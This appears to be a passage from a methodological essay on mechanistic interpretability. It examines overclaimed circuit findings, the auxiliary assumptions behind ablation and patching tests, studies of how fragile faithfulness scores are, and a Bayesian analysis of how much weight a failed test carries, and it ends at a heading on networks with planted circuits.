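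The share of claims rated as stronger than their evidence ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 gave 42% with a fixed prompt and 53.5% in longer interactive sessions. The interval of 44% to 63% reflects only the choice of papers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Agreement between models doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate, because they all trained on the interpretability literature and may have learned the same habits of reading from it.

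Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scheme itself. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist for authors at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" under association. Both placements are defensible, because many researchers use the verb to mean only "is decodable from". But a classifier study that uses "encodes" exceeds its evidence by two rungs under the codebook and not at all under the checklist.

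The phrase "the circuit" raises a similar problem. The codebook puts it on the top rung because it suggests that there is only one circuit. But Joshi and colleagues explain elsewhere that finding a circuit without showing that it is the only one is a failure to rule out alternatives, which can happen on any rung, rather than a mismatch between rungs.

The study also doesn't measure how common hedging is. The coders treated "may encode" as "encodes", which is reasonable because "may" hedges confidence. But they also treated "partially reverse-engineer" as "reverse-engineer", although "partially" limits the claim's scope. Only 3 of the 99 excessive claims have a note of an explicit hedge in the source. This suggests that explicit hedges rarely accompanied the strong wording, but the coders did not systematically record qualifications elsewhere in each paper.

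### Papers without a list of assumptions

The other count, from Lin and Liu (2026), concerns what papers leave out. This is the *Position* paper that criticized Wang and colleagues for not disclosing what their causal claim depends on. Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal claim to follow from a result. These overlap heavily with auxiliary assumptions. For example, a researcher must assume that the metric tracks the behaviour both to predict a result from an explanation and to argue for the explanation from the result.

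Lin and Liu chose ten well-known or recent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into simpler features) and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them in part. None contained what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, though three had a partial substitute, such as a sensitivity analysis. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would connect the score to the claim.

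One person did all the coding, and at least one verdict is questionable. The IOI paper is coded as having no falsifiability test. But Lin and Liu themselves list circuit completeness as an assumption of activation patching, and Wang and colleagues clearly put that assumption to a test it could fail in the IOI paper, where they reported that the circuit failed the completeness test for some sets of heads.

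The lack of a dedicated section is also weak evidence, because authors can state assumptions anywhere in a paper. Still, anyone who wants a full list of the assumptions in one of these ten papers has to compile it from scattered remarks, if they exist.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people coding separately. Neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. But the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract has no room for such a section, so the result was almost inevitable and doesn't show whether the full texts lack one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they coded from abstracts but still call the result robust.

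The extension's other results are less reliable. The two coders agreed on how to code the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers. The number of papers that put a score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

### A strong headline with a weak fallback

Neither count tracks a single claim through a whole paper. Suppose the phrase "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" appears in a paper's abstract, and the discussion includes a concession that other circuits may exist. "The circuit" could mean the only circuit or just the one reported in the paper. If another team finds a separate set of heads that does the same job, the claim is false only under the first reading.

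A paper's wording can allow both a strong reading, that the circuit is the only one for the task, and a weaker reading, that there may be others, even if no one wrote anything false or meant to mislead. Someone who cites the paper after reading the abstract will probably repeat the strong reading. A critic who finds a second circuit will be told that no one claimed there was only one. The IOI paper avoids this particular problem by referring to "a circuit" in its subtitle.

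The two readings of "encodes" let an author avoid refutation in the same way. If an ablation finds no effect, the author can say that "encodes" meant only that a classifier can recover the information. To check whether this is fair, a reader can replace the strongest version of the claim with the weakest and see which of the paper's conclusions still follow.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. At most one account can be true if each is read as describing the full mechanism, but both can be true on the weaker reading, in which each describes only what one set of experiments revealed. Readers of the first two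 papers had no good way to know that they should prefer the weaker reading.

Explanations written by language models can routinely combine a strong label with weak evidence. In a common procedure, a model reads passages that activate a feature of a network and writes a short description of it. Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. A very vague description, such as "responds to various words", should score badly because it also fits passages where the feature is inactive.

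But a good score is evidence only of association, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The label "deception" suggests that the network uses the feature to represent deception, but the score supports only the claim that the feature tends to be active on text about deception. Even random structure can score highly. The label is vague about the feature's role, and that vagueness does not lower the score.

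We don't know how often interpretability papers combine a strong headline claim with a weaker fallback claim. Joshi and colleagues believe many use strong language in the abstract and hedge in the body, but they give no count. The nearly equal rates for abstracts and other sections don't contradict this belief, since the coders ignored hedges in both.

### Weak verbs in medical research

The closest measurement comes from medicine. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) examined 60 studies, published in *The BMJ* in 2018, that followed people over time without assigning treatments at random. In 12 of the abstracts (20%), one part was causal and another only associational. Nine of these stated an aim of examining an association but drew a causal conclusion, for instance that a treatment "is safe". The other three stated a causal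 aim but concluded only that there was an association. Eleven of the 12 abstracts were already inconsistent at submission, so peer review had not caused the problem in those cases.

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 studies from 18 leading journals. They looked at the main sentence about the result in each abstract. The most common linking word was "associate" or a variant of it, used in 45.7% of the sentences, while fewer than 1% used "cause". Yet reviewers judged that just over half of all the sentences implied a causal relationship moderately or strongly.

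About a third of the abstracts also recommended acting on the findings. In 44.5% of those, the recommendation required a stronger causal claim than the one made about the result itself. A reader who objects to the recommendation can be told that the study reported only an association. Haber and colleagues similarly argue that indirect causal wording may shield a study from criticism of its causal reasoning.

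Some epidemiologists criticize the habit. Hernán (2018), in *The C-Word*, argues that researchers with a causal question should say so, because euphemisms make the question ambiguous and lead to mistakes in the analysis and exaggerated interpretations. Others would let researchers state a causal aim but have them describe the results as associations, so that journalists don't turn a correlation into health advice.

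Interpretability has nearly the opposite habit. Epidemiologists often can't intervene, and some journals forbid causal language outside randomised trials, so they may use a weak verb even when they mean a causal claim. Circuit researchers can intervene as often as they like and face no such ban, so they may use a strong verb to report a single patching experiment. Replacing "encodes" with "is associated with" throughout the circuit literature would therefore probably not make its claims clearer. Haber and colleagues found that "associate" was the most common linking word even in the 105 randomised trials they included for comparison, although such trials are much better suited to causal conclusions.

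*Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites earlier audits that found causal language in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition, and in 60% of social-work studies whose designs did not justify it. The percentages from the two fields are not comparable because each audit had its own list of causal words, and some counted any causal wording in an observational study as a mistake.

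Careful human readers also often disagree about how strong a sentence is. Haber and colleagues gave their reviewers training, written guidance and a forum for discussing difficult cases. Even so, two reviewers who independently read the same abstract gave its main sentence the same rating only 35% of the time, and their alpha was 0.29. The language models' alpha was 0.56, but their task was easier because their codebook assigned many of the verbs to a rung in advance. Of 47 reviewers who rated the word "associate" on its own, 26 thought it implied at least some causation.

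## The assumptions behind a causal test and how each can take the blame

Most causal tests of a circuit rely on seven auxiliary assumptions about the ablation, the metric, the dataset, the division into components, compensation, the threshold and the code. If any of them fails, the test can reject a true explanation, which is the case defenders bring up, or accept a false one.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching. Circuit completeness means that the patched components account for every causal pathway behind the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means that patching does not switch on normally dormant parallel circuits. Metric sufficiency means that the metric reflects the causal property the researcher cares about. The last two appear below in a broader form, but completeness does not. A researcher who claims to have found the whole circuit has made completeness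 part of the explanation, and so can't blame it when the explanation fails a test.

### The ablation leaves the network in a normal state

An ablation should remove what a component contributes and disturb nothing else. Setting a head's output to zero may not do this, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Suppose head 8.3, the invented head from earlier, copies the subject's number, and a researcher tests its circuit by zeroing every head outside it. The later layers then receive input unlike anything they received in training and may produce nonsense, in which case the true explanation fails the test. The same disturbance can help a false explanation. If head 8.3 doesn't carry the subject's number, but zeroing it disrupts the later layers enough that the model gets its verbs wrong, the head will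 seem to carry the number.

Replacing activations with averages or with values from other inputs keeps the network closer to its usual state, but it preserves whatever the reference sentences have in common. This is why Wang and colleagues did not average over ordinary IOI sentences. If all the reference sentences have plural subjects, a circuit without the heads that detect number can still pass, because the replacement values already encode the plural. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a related limitation of patching between paired prompts. If part of a circuit behaves the same on both prompts of each pair, patching won't reveal it, even when the task depends on it.

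When a circuit fails an ablation test, its defenders usually say that the ablation pushed the network out of distribution, into states it never enters on ordinary text. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), a circuit for the decision to recite memorised text had a faithfulness of up to 0.95 with the original patching method, but did poorly when activations were replaced with zeros or dataset averages. The paper calls this expected, since such methods often push activations too far out of distribution. That is plausible for zeros but less so for averages, which researchers adopted partly to avoid this problem. The paper also offers an explanation less favourable to the circuit, that its effect depends heavily on the specially constructed pairs of inputs.

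When several ablation methods give the same result, neither side can attribute it to the choice of method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a task in which a model has to add one to every sum, so that 2 + 2 makes 5. Removing the responsible heads cut accuracy on the task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value chosen for each example.

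### The metric tracks the behaviour

A coarse metric such as accuracy can miss a real effect, making a true explanation appear to fail. Defenders of the explanation then blame the metric, and they are sometimes right. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components rank as most important.

An average can hide the opposite problem. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the IOI circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With averages in place of every head outside it, the circuit kept 95.6% of the model's logit difference, with an empty circuit's score counted as zero. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, and gave the right name on the rest. These mismatches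 barely affect the average logit difference because the model's mistakes are so rare.

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how the model does the task, so a defender can answer that the model's mistakes are a different behaviour. This is fair if they claimed to explain only the model's successes.

### The dataset isolates the behaviour

If the subject is the first noun in every test sentence, a head that copies the first noun's number will pass every test for a head that copies the subject's number. The dataset can also make a true explanation fail. If most sentences have no noun between subject and verb, the model can choose the right verb form from the nearest noun, and ablating head 8.3 will change little. A defender will say that these sentences allowed a shortcut or, if a critic supplied them, that they are not proper instances of the task.

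Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position to the IOI circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. They then replaced the information that the added heads took from the object in the sentence with what the heads would have taken from a different object, such as "snack" instead of "bone". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes that only the larger circuit had reproduced. At least in these cases, the model's choice of name depends partly on the object being given away, and the original explanation doesn't mention objects.

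### The components are cut at the right grain

A researcher has to divide a network into parts before testing any of them, and the network's computations may not follow those divisions. Removing a head removes everything it does. If head 8.3 copies the subject's number but also feeds a process that favours the wrong verb, the effects of removing it can cancel, and a true explanation then fails the test. In such cases, defenders say that the information is spread over several heads or occupies a small part of one. Researchers can patch a single direction within a head's output, but they disagree about what such patches show.

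A test that is too coarse lets false explanations pass. Automated methods often select individual connections between components, but many researchers then test the circuit by keeping all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In the worst cases, nearly all of the circuit's apparent success came from connections outside it.

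### Nothing compensates

Other heads may take over the function of an ablated head, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in the IOI circuit. The output then changes little, so a true claim that the ablated head was important seems false.

Single ablations are also poor at finding backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, and tested how well the ranking identified the backups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking based on ablating heads after others had been ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

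Heads can also perform the same function without any of them changing its output when another is removed. Suppose the sign of a score decides the model's answer, the score is −1, and two heads contribute −0.5 each. Removing either head leaves −0.5 and the same answer. But patching in one head's activation from a run where it contributes +0.75 raises the score to +0.25 and reverses the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the effect of a patch depends on how much the component's activation differs between two runs, while the effect of an ablation depends on its level in one run, and that in general the size of one effect does not bound the size of the other. A defender who says that other heads perform the same function may therefore be right.

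Redundancy can also make a false explanation pass a test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared its circuit with a set of heads labelled "Near-zero". In one model, for several languages, keeping only the Near-zero heads and setting the rest to zero preserved accuracy better than keeping any other set. Yet removing the Near-zero heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads duplicated their work, or that the ablation had removed heads that interfered. Someone who had run only the first test could have credited the wrong heads. A patch can mislead similarly if it works by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu's pathway exclusivity rules this out.

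### The threshold is apt

Researchers have to choose how large a component's effect must be for it to count as part of the circuit, and how high the circuit must score to pass. With a strict threshold for including components, a correct account of the main heads can score badly because the circuit omits many small contributors. Loosening the threshold enough makes the test trivial to pass, since a circuit that contains the entire network reproduces its behavior perfectly.

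*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, where 1 would match the full model. With lower thresholds for including a component, the scores approached 1, but slowly and unevenly. A defender can nearly always say that a larger circuit would have passed, but this defense is weak unless the size or threshold was fixed beforehand.

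Researchers can check how much the threshold matters by trying nearby values. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, their circuits changed in size by a factor of two to three, but the circuits' performance on other inputs changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

### The code is right

A program that ablates the wrong token position can make a true explanation fail the test, and one that leaves supposedly ablated components running can make any circuit look faithful. Crashes do less harm because everyone notices them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tried seven documented circuit-finding objectives from a public software library, and one of them stopped with an error all 220 times. Bayat Makou and colleagues abandoned the original code for ACDC, a common discovery method, because its metric collapsed on their models in early tests. If they had trusted the metric, they might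 have blamed the circuits. Defenders of an explanation usually raise the possibility of faulty code against replications, which seldom run exactly the same code as the original study.

### How much one circuit's score can change

Researchers have measured how much some of these assumptions matter. The best-known attempt is by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They took circuits that others had published, left them unchanged and varied the tests. They describe an ablation by six choices:

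- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what values to put in
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Each of the seven earlier studies they surveyed had used a different combination.

The original combination gave the IOI circuit a faithfulness of 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When Miller and colleagues did this at the specific token positions in the circuit, which they thought best represented the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating with values from a single other input gave lower scores than ablating with averages, although the difference was statistically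 significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Scores rose with the number of sentences in the average and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Let F be the circuit's logit difference on a sentence and M the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all sentences and then divided:

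> mean(F) / mean(M) × 100

Dividing on each sentence first and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages:

> mean(F / M × 100)

The two formulas can give different results. Suppose M is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and F is 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The first formula gives 85%, and the second gives 288%, because dividing 0.5 by 0.1 gives the second sentence a score of 500%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

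One circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing activations with those for an athlete from another sport gave 0% correct answers, because the replacements pointed to a wrong sport. Using average activations instead gave a very different result. Miller and colleagues note that the 0% doesn't refute the original study, because the original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit.

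One interesting case is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program, so its workings were already known. It computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. The only useful information one of its connections carries is each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. But replacing the connection's values with those from another input preserves the information, so this second test leaves the connection out. Three automated discovery methods seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their output with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three matched the other circuit perfectly.

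Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, ablating with zeros tests for both the mechanism that decides to output a name and the one that picks which name, whereas ablating with averages tests only for the second. Some conflicts between ablations are not errors, because the ablations test for different things. But this doesn't justify every difference they found. For example, averaging before dividing changes the result without changing the task.

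Later researchers often repeat their tests with another replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main experiments with averages as the replacement values, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* used four kinds of replacement value. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much its effects depend on the replacement value, rather than assuming that a single circuit is right for every value.

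The IOI circuit's score still depends on the choice of ablation. Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.956 with averages and 0.906 with optimal ablation, which uses constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's, but only 0.644 with values from other inputs. With a pass mark of 0.8, the circuit would pass under the first two ablations and fail under the third. Yet the circuit reproduced the largest share of the model's mistakes, 40.6%, with values from other inputs.

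### Mahale's grid of 15,840 analyses

Researchers may also find a different circuit if they use a different ablation or metric. Mahale measured how often two defensible analyses of the IOI task in GPT-2 small lead to different conclusions. This matters to Mahale because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is poor evidence if a second auditor would have reported a different one.

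The study varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the source of the replacement values, the metric, the threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. Each complete set of choices is a specification. One discovery objective crashed, but 15,840 specifications ran with the others, and 7,561 of those yielded a circuit. A fixed program translated each circuit into a simple claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how many components the circuit involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

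Two specifications picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The commonest claim, with 41.1%, credited the early layers with a distributed circuit. The next, with 28.5%, credited the late layers with a sparse one. Fixing any one of the seven choices did not help much, and the metric mattered most:

| What all analysts share | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
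| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompts | 72.3% |
| Source of replacement values | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size (a result, not a choice) | 27.5% |

In the last row, which compares circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often than random ones (27.5% against 42.3%), so the methods do detect something about the model. Size also explains much of the conflict between early-layer and late-layer claims. Judging by the counts, most of the early-layer claims came from circuits with at least 5,000 of the network's 32,491 connections, while the sparse late-layer circuits must have been far smaller. Two analysts who report circuits of 10 and 10,000 connections may differ mainly about how much to include.

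Some real disagreement remains. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still credited different layers. Even this average favors the methods, because it includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed. At sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the full claim differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits disagreed less than discovered ones, but random circuits of that size touch nearly every head and MLP, so they can hardly lead to different claims.

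The 73.2% also depends on which specifications survived. The threshold rule eliminated 52.3% of the specifications because it admitted no circuit for them. Only 0.3% failed this way with comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit hurts, compared with 77.9% with sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the surviving claims instead of the planned quarter. A different rule could have raised or lowered the 73.2%.

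The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but has not yet run it. Mahale also treats every published option in the grid as equally defensible, although some options may test different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argued. The claims concern only location and size, so the study doesn't show whether analysts would agree on what each head does.

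### Whether different circuits do the same thing

The median pair of circuits in the grid shared only 4% of their connections. This low overlap would matter less if circuits with different connections did the same computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found an apparent case of this.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task. Each model was given five tokens followed by a sixth, then ten distractors, then the first five again, and had to supply the sixth. In some conditions all the tokens were rare in the model's training text, and in others all were common. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as if the models had specialised machinery for each. But the connections found with one group of tokens also helped on the others, and the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits'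 performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same group of tokens gave different circuits. The researchers suggest that the discovery method draws from a set of interchangeable circuits.

Finding no difference is weak evidence if the tests couldn't have detected one, so they ran a control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in those models. It could still have missed advantages of roughly one to three percentage points of accuracy on the copying task.

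Mahale answers that the circuits in the grid are not interchangeable. Using the agreement measures from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits matched on 60.3% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

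This reply is weaker than it looks, because the least accurate circuits were right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names would be, and we shouldn't expect circuits that can't do the task to agree. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 where circuits reached 95% accuracy. That is harder to explain away, although kappa is a poor measure of agreement when nearly every answer is right.

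The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and kept the ablation, the metric and the discovery method the same. Mahale changed nearly everything and found that the choice of prompts contributed little to the disagreement. One method may well return many versions of the same mechanism while different methods return circuits that do different things.

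### Which claims survive a change of method

Sheng and Fu (2026) suggest in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the answer depends on the claim. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs and asked whether an ordinary model shares a circuit with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero.

The overlap between the two models' ten most used attention heads was 0.666, where 1 means identical sets. But many heads had tied scores, and the code broke ties in list order, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. The claim that the two models share a circuit therefore had little support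 beyond the code's tie-breaking rule.

Other claims held up better. Sheng and Fu ranked three training histories by the size of the circuits they led to. The ranking stayed the same when they extracted one kind of circuit again and when they represented the attention heads of two other kinds differently, but it changed when they raised one threshold from 0.04 to 0.08.

They also removed components that appeared in a model's circuits for multi-step proofs but not in its circuits for the single steps. Accuracy on the multi-step proofs fell from at least 97.5% on every task to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the matching single steps stayed at 99.5% or higher. The claim that these components matter specifically for combining steps could easily have failed this test, since general damage would have lowered both scores.

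## Deciding how far a failed test counts against the circuit

According to Duhem's argument, a failed test shows that the explanation or one of its assumptions is false, but not how much confidence a researcher should lose in each. Bayesians treat confidence as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. They think a failed test usually lowers confidence in the explanation and in the assumptions by different amounts, which depend on how probable each was beforehand and how probable the failure would be if both, one or neither were true. Jon Dorling applied this approach to Duhem's problem in 1979.

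### A calculation for head 8.3

Let H be the claim that head 8.3 copies the subject's number to the last word before the verb. Let A be the assumption that the test is sound, which combines all the auxiliary assumptions. The researcher predicts that patching the head's activation from a singular sentence into a plural one will reduce the model's preference for "are" by at least a stated amount. The preference falls by less, so the test has failed.

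The numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, the researcher gives the claim, H, a probability of 0.7 and the assumption that the test is sound, A, a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. A sound test would rarely reject a true claim, so the failure has a probability of 0.05 if the test is sound and the claim is true. If the test is sound and the claim is false, the failure has a probability of 0.9. If the test is unsound, its result has little to do with the claim, so the failure has a probability of 0.6 whether the claim is true or false.

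| | Before the test | Probability of failure | Product | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, test sound | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| Claim true, test unsound | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.168 | 0.40 |
| Claim false, test sound | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.38 |
| Claim false, test unsound | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.423, the overall probability of a failure, and dividing each product by 0.423 gives the last column. In that column, the two rows in which the claim is true add up to 0.45, the new probability of H. The two rows in which the test is sound add up to 0.43, the new probability of A.

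The failure almost rules out a true claim with a good test. It barely helps decide between the two explanations that people would argue about, a true claim with a bad test (0.40) and a false claim with a good test (0.38).

H lost more probability than A, although the researcher had trusted it more, because a failure was most likely if the claim was false and the test was sound. If the probability of failure in that case had been 0.6 instead of 0.9, H would have fallen only to 0.51, and A would have fallen to 0.35.

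Now suppose that the researcher had first run a control, and that its result had raised A to 0.95. The same failure then lowers H from 0.7 to 0.17. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if H is false divided by its probability if H is true:

> With A at 0.6: 0.78 / 0.27 = 2.9
>
> With A at 0.95: 0.885 / 0.0775 = 11.4

The 0.27, for instance, is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, a weighted average over a sound and an unsound test. The odds on H (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) shrink by the likelihood ratio. The control made the failure count about four times as much against the claim.

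### Why a better test cannot rescue a vague claim

If the researcher had claimed only that head 8.3 "is involved in" agreement, a failure would be quite likely even if the claim were true and the test sound, because the head could be involved in many ways that this patch would not reveal. Suppose the probability of failure in that case is 0.8 instead of 0.05, with everything else unchanged.

The failure now lowers the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.68. If the probability of A is 0.95, the result is still 0.68 after rounding. Even a perfect test would lower it only to 0.67, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. For the specific claim, the limit is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. The wording of the claim sets this limit, and controls can only bring a test closer to it, so someone with a vague claim and an unreliable test should fix the wording first.

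If the probability that the test is sound (A) starts at 0.6, the vague claim's failure even raises it slightly, to 0.67, because a sound test would probably have given this result whether or not the claim was true.

A vague claim should start with a higher probability than a specific one, because it is true whenever the specific one is and in other cases too. The higher starting probability doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so the failed test is still weak evidence against the vague claim.

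### The objection that anyone can choose the starting probabilities

Two researchers who agree on everything except the initial probability of H can both update correctly on the failed test and still reach different conclusions. An enthusiast who starts with H at 0.95 still gives it 0.87 after the failure but gives A only 0.19, and so concludes that the test was probably unsound. A sceptic who starts with H at 0.3 lowers it to 0.13 and trusts the test slightly more than before, with A at 0.62.

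The philosopher Elliott Sober objects in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* that if the starting probabilities are only personal degrees of belief, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to blame one part more than the other. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, likewise argues that Bayesian reconstructions don't show which hypothesis to blame, though scientists regularly find out. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and he proposes another Bayesian solution.

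Someone who keeps defending a circuit after a failed test is therefore not necessarily being irrational. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) points out that such persistence, though often attributed to bias, can also follow from purely rational principles when auxiliary hypotheses can be blamed for the failure. If a researcher gives ablation tests only a 0.2 probability of being sound, a failed test lowers the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.63. The same researcher should then also give little weight to a passed ablation test.

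The objection applies less to the likelihood ratio than to the probabilities assigned to H. The enthusiast and the sceptic disagreed about H before and after the test, but the failure reduced the odds on H by the same factor of 2.9 for both. They agreed on how strongly the failure counted against H because they agreed on the test's error rates, which researchers can measure. A paper could therefore report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting probability for H.

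### Comparing likelihoods

Sober would drop the starting probabilities and look only at how probable each combination makes the result. In his example, Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, and nobody knows which of two companies made the kit. Each company had tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have tuberculosis and 1,000 known not to. The Madison kit gave positive results for 997 of the people with tuberculosis and 2 of those without it, and the Middleton kit for 990 and 5.

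If the kit came from Madison, the positive result is about 500 times as probable with tuberculosis as without it. If it came from Middleton, the result is 198 times as probable. Either way, the result is strong evidence that Newman has tuberculosis. It is very weak evidence about which kit was used, since it slightly favours Madison if he is ill and favours Middleton by 5 to 2 if he isn't. The same evidence can therefore affect a hypothesis and an assumption quite differently, and we can see this without knowing how common tuberculosis is.

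The numbers for head 8.3 have a similar pattern. If the test is sound, the failure is 18 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If the test is unsound, the failure is equally likely either way. The failure therefore doesn't support the claim in either case. If the claim is true, the failure is 12 times as likely with an unsound test as with a sound one, but if the claim is false, it is 1.5 times as likely with a sound test. Unlike in Newman's case, though, a defender who insists that the test was unsound can still say that the failure is not evidence about the claim.

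Sober's method works best when each hypothesis gives the result a definite probability. The hypothesis that head 8.3 does not copy the subject's number doesn't give one, because the head might copy some other word's number or do nothing. The 0.9 in the example is an average over these possibilities, and there is often no objective way to weight them. The claim that the head "is involved in agreement" has the same problem, which is another reason vague claims are hard to test.

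The remedy is to compare the claim with a specific rival. Suppose the rival is that head 8.3 copies the grammatical number of the nearest noun. The researcher patches from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun is "cabinet" in both, so the rival predicts no change in the verb, while the original claim predicts a shift towards "is". If there is no shift, the result favours the rival over the original claim.

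For claims with adjustable parts, Sober uses model selection, which fits those parts to old data and then rates the claim by how well it predicts new data. If a researcher can't say in advance how large the effect of head 8.3 should be, they can estimate it on half of the sentences and use that estimate to predict the effect on the other half.

### Assumptions as tools

A probability of 0.6 is too high if A means that every assumption is strictly true. Some of the assumptions are almost certainly false in that sense. An ablation, for example, never leaves the rest of the network in exactly its normal state. The probability of A should then be close to zero, and no failed test would count for much against any circuit.

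Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, offers a way around this. He argues that auxiliary hypotheses in a test are usually more like instruments than like premises of an argument, so what matters is whether they are reliable for the job. One of his examples is the use of pendulums to decide between Newton's theory of gravity and that of Christiaan Huygens. The two theories implied different shapes for the Earth, and so different strengths of gravity at different places on its surface. Experimenters measured gravity by finding how long a pendulum had to be to swing once per second, using a formula that relates acceleration a to length l and period T:

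> a = 4π² × l / T²

The formula is false because it ignores the width of the swing. But the error is negligible for narrow swings, so Huygens told his experimenters to keep them narrow. The test was good despite its false assumption. Similarly, someone who knows that a thermometer always reads 20 degrees too high can still use it.

On this view, A should mean that the test gives the right answer often enough for the question at hand. The researcher needs evidence that this ablation works on this sort of claim in this sort of model, but not a complete theory of what ablation does to networks. Dethier mentions two ways to check a tool separately from the hypothesis, and circuit researchers can use both. They can use the tool for the same job in another setting, or replace it with a different tool that can do the same job.

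### Networks with a planted circuit

The companies in Sober's example could measure their kits' error rates because they had patients whose condition they already knew. The equivalent for circuits is a network whose circuit is known because someone built it in.

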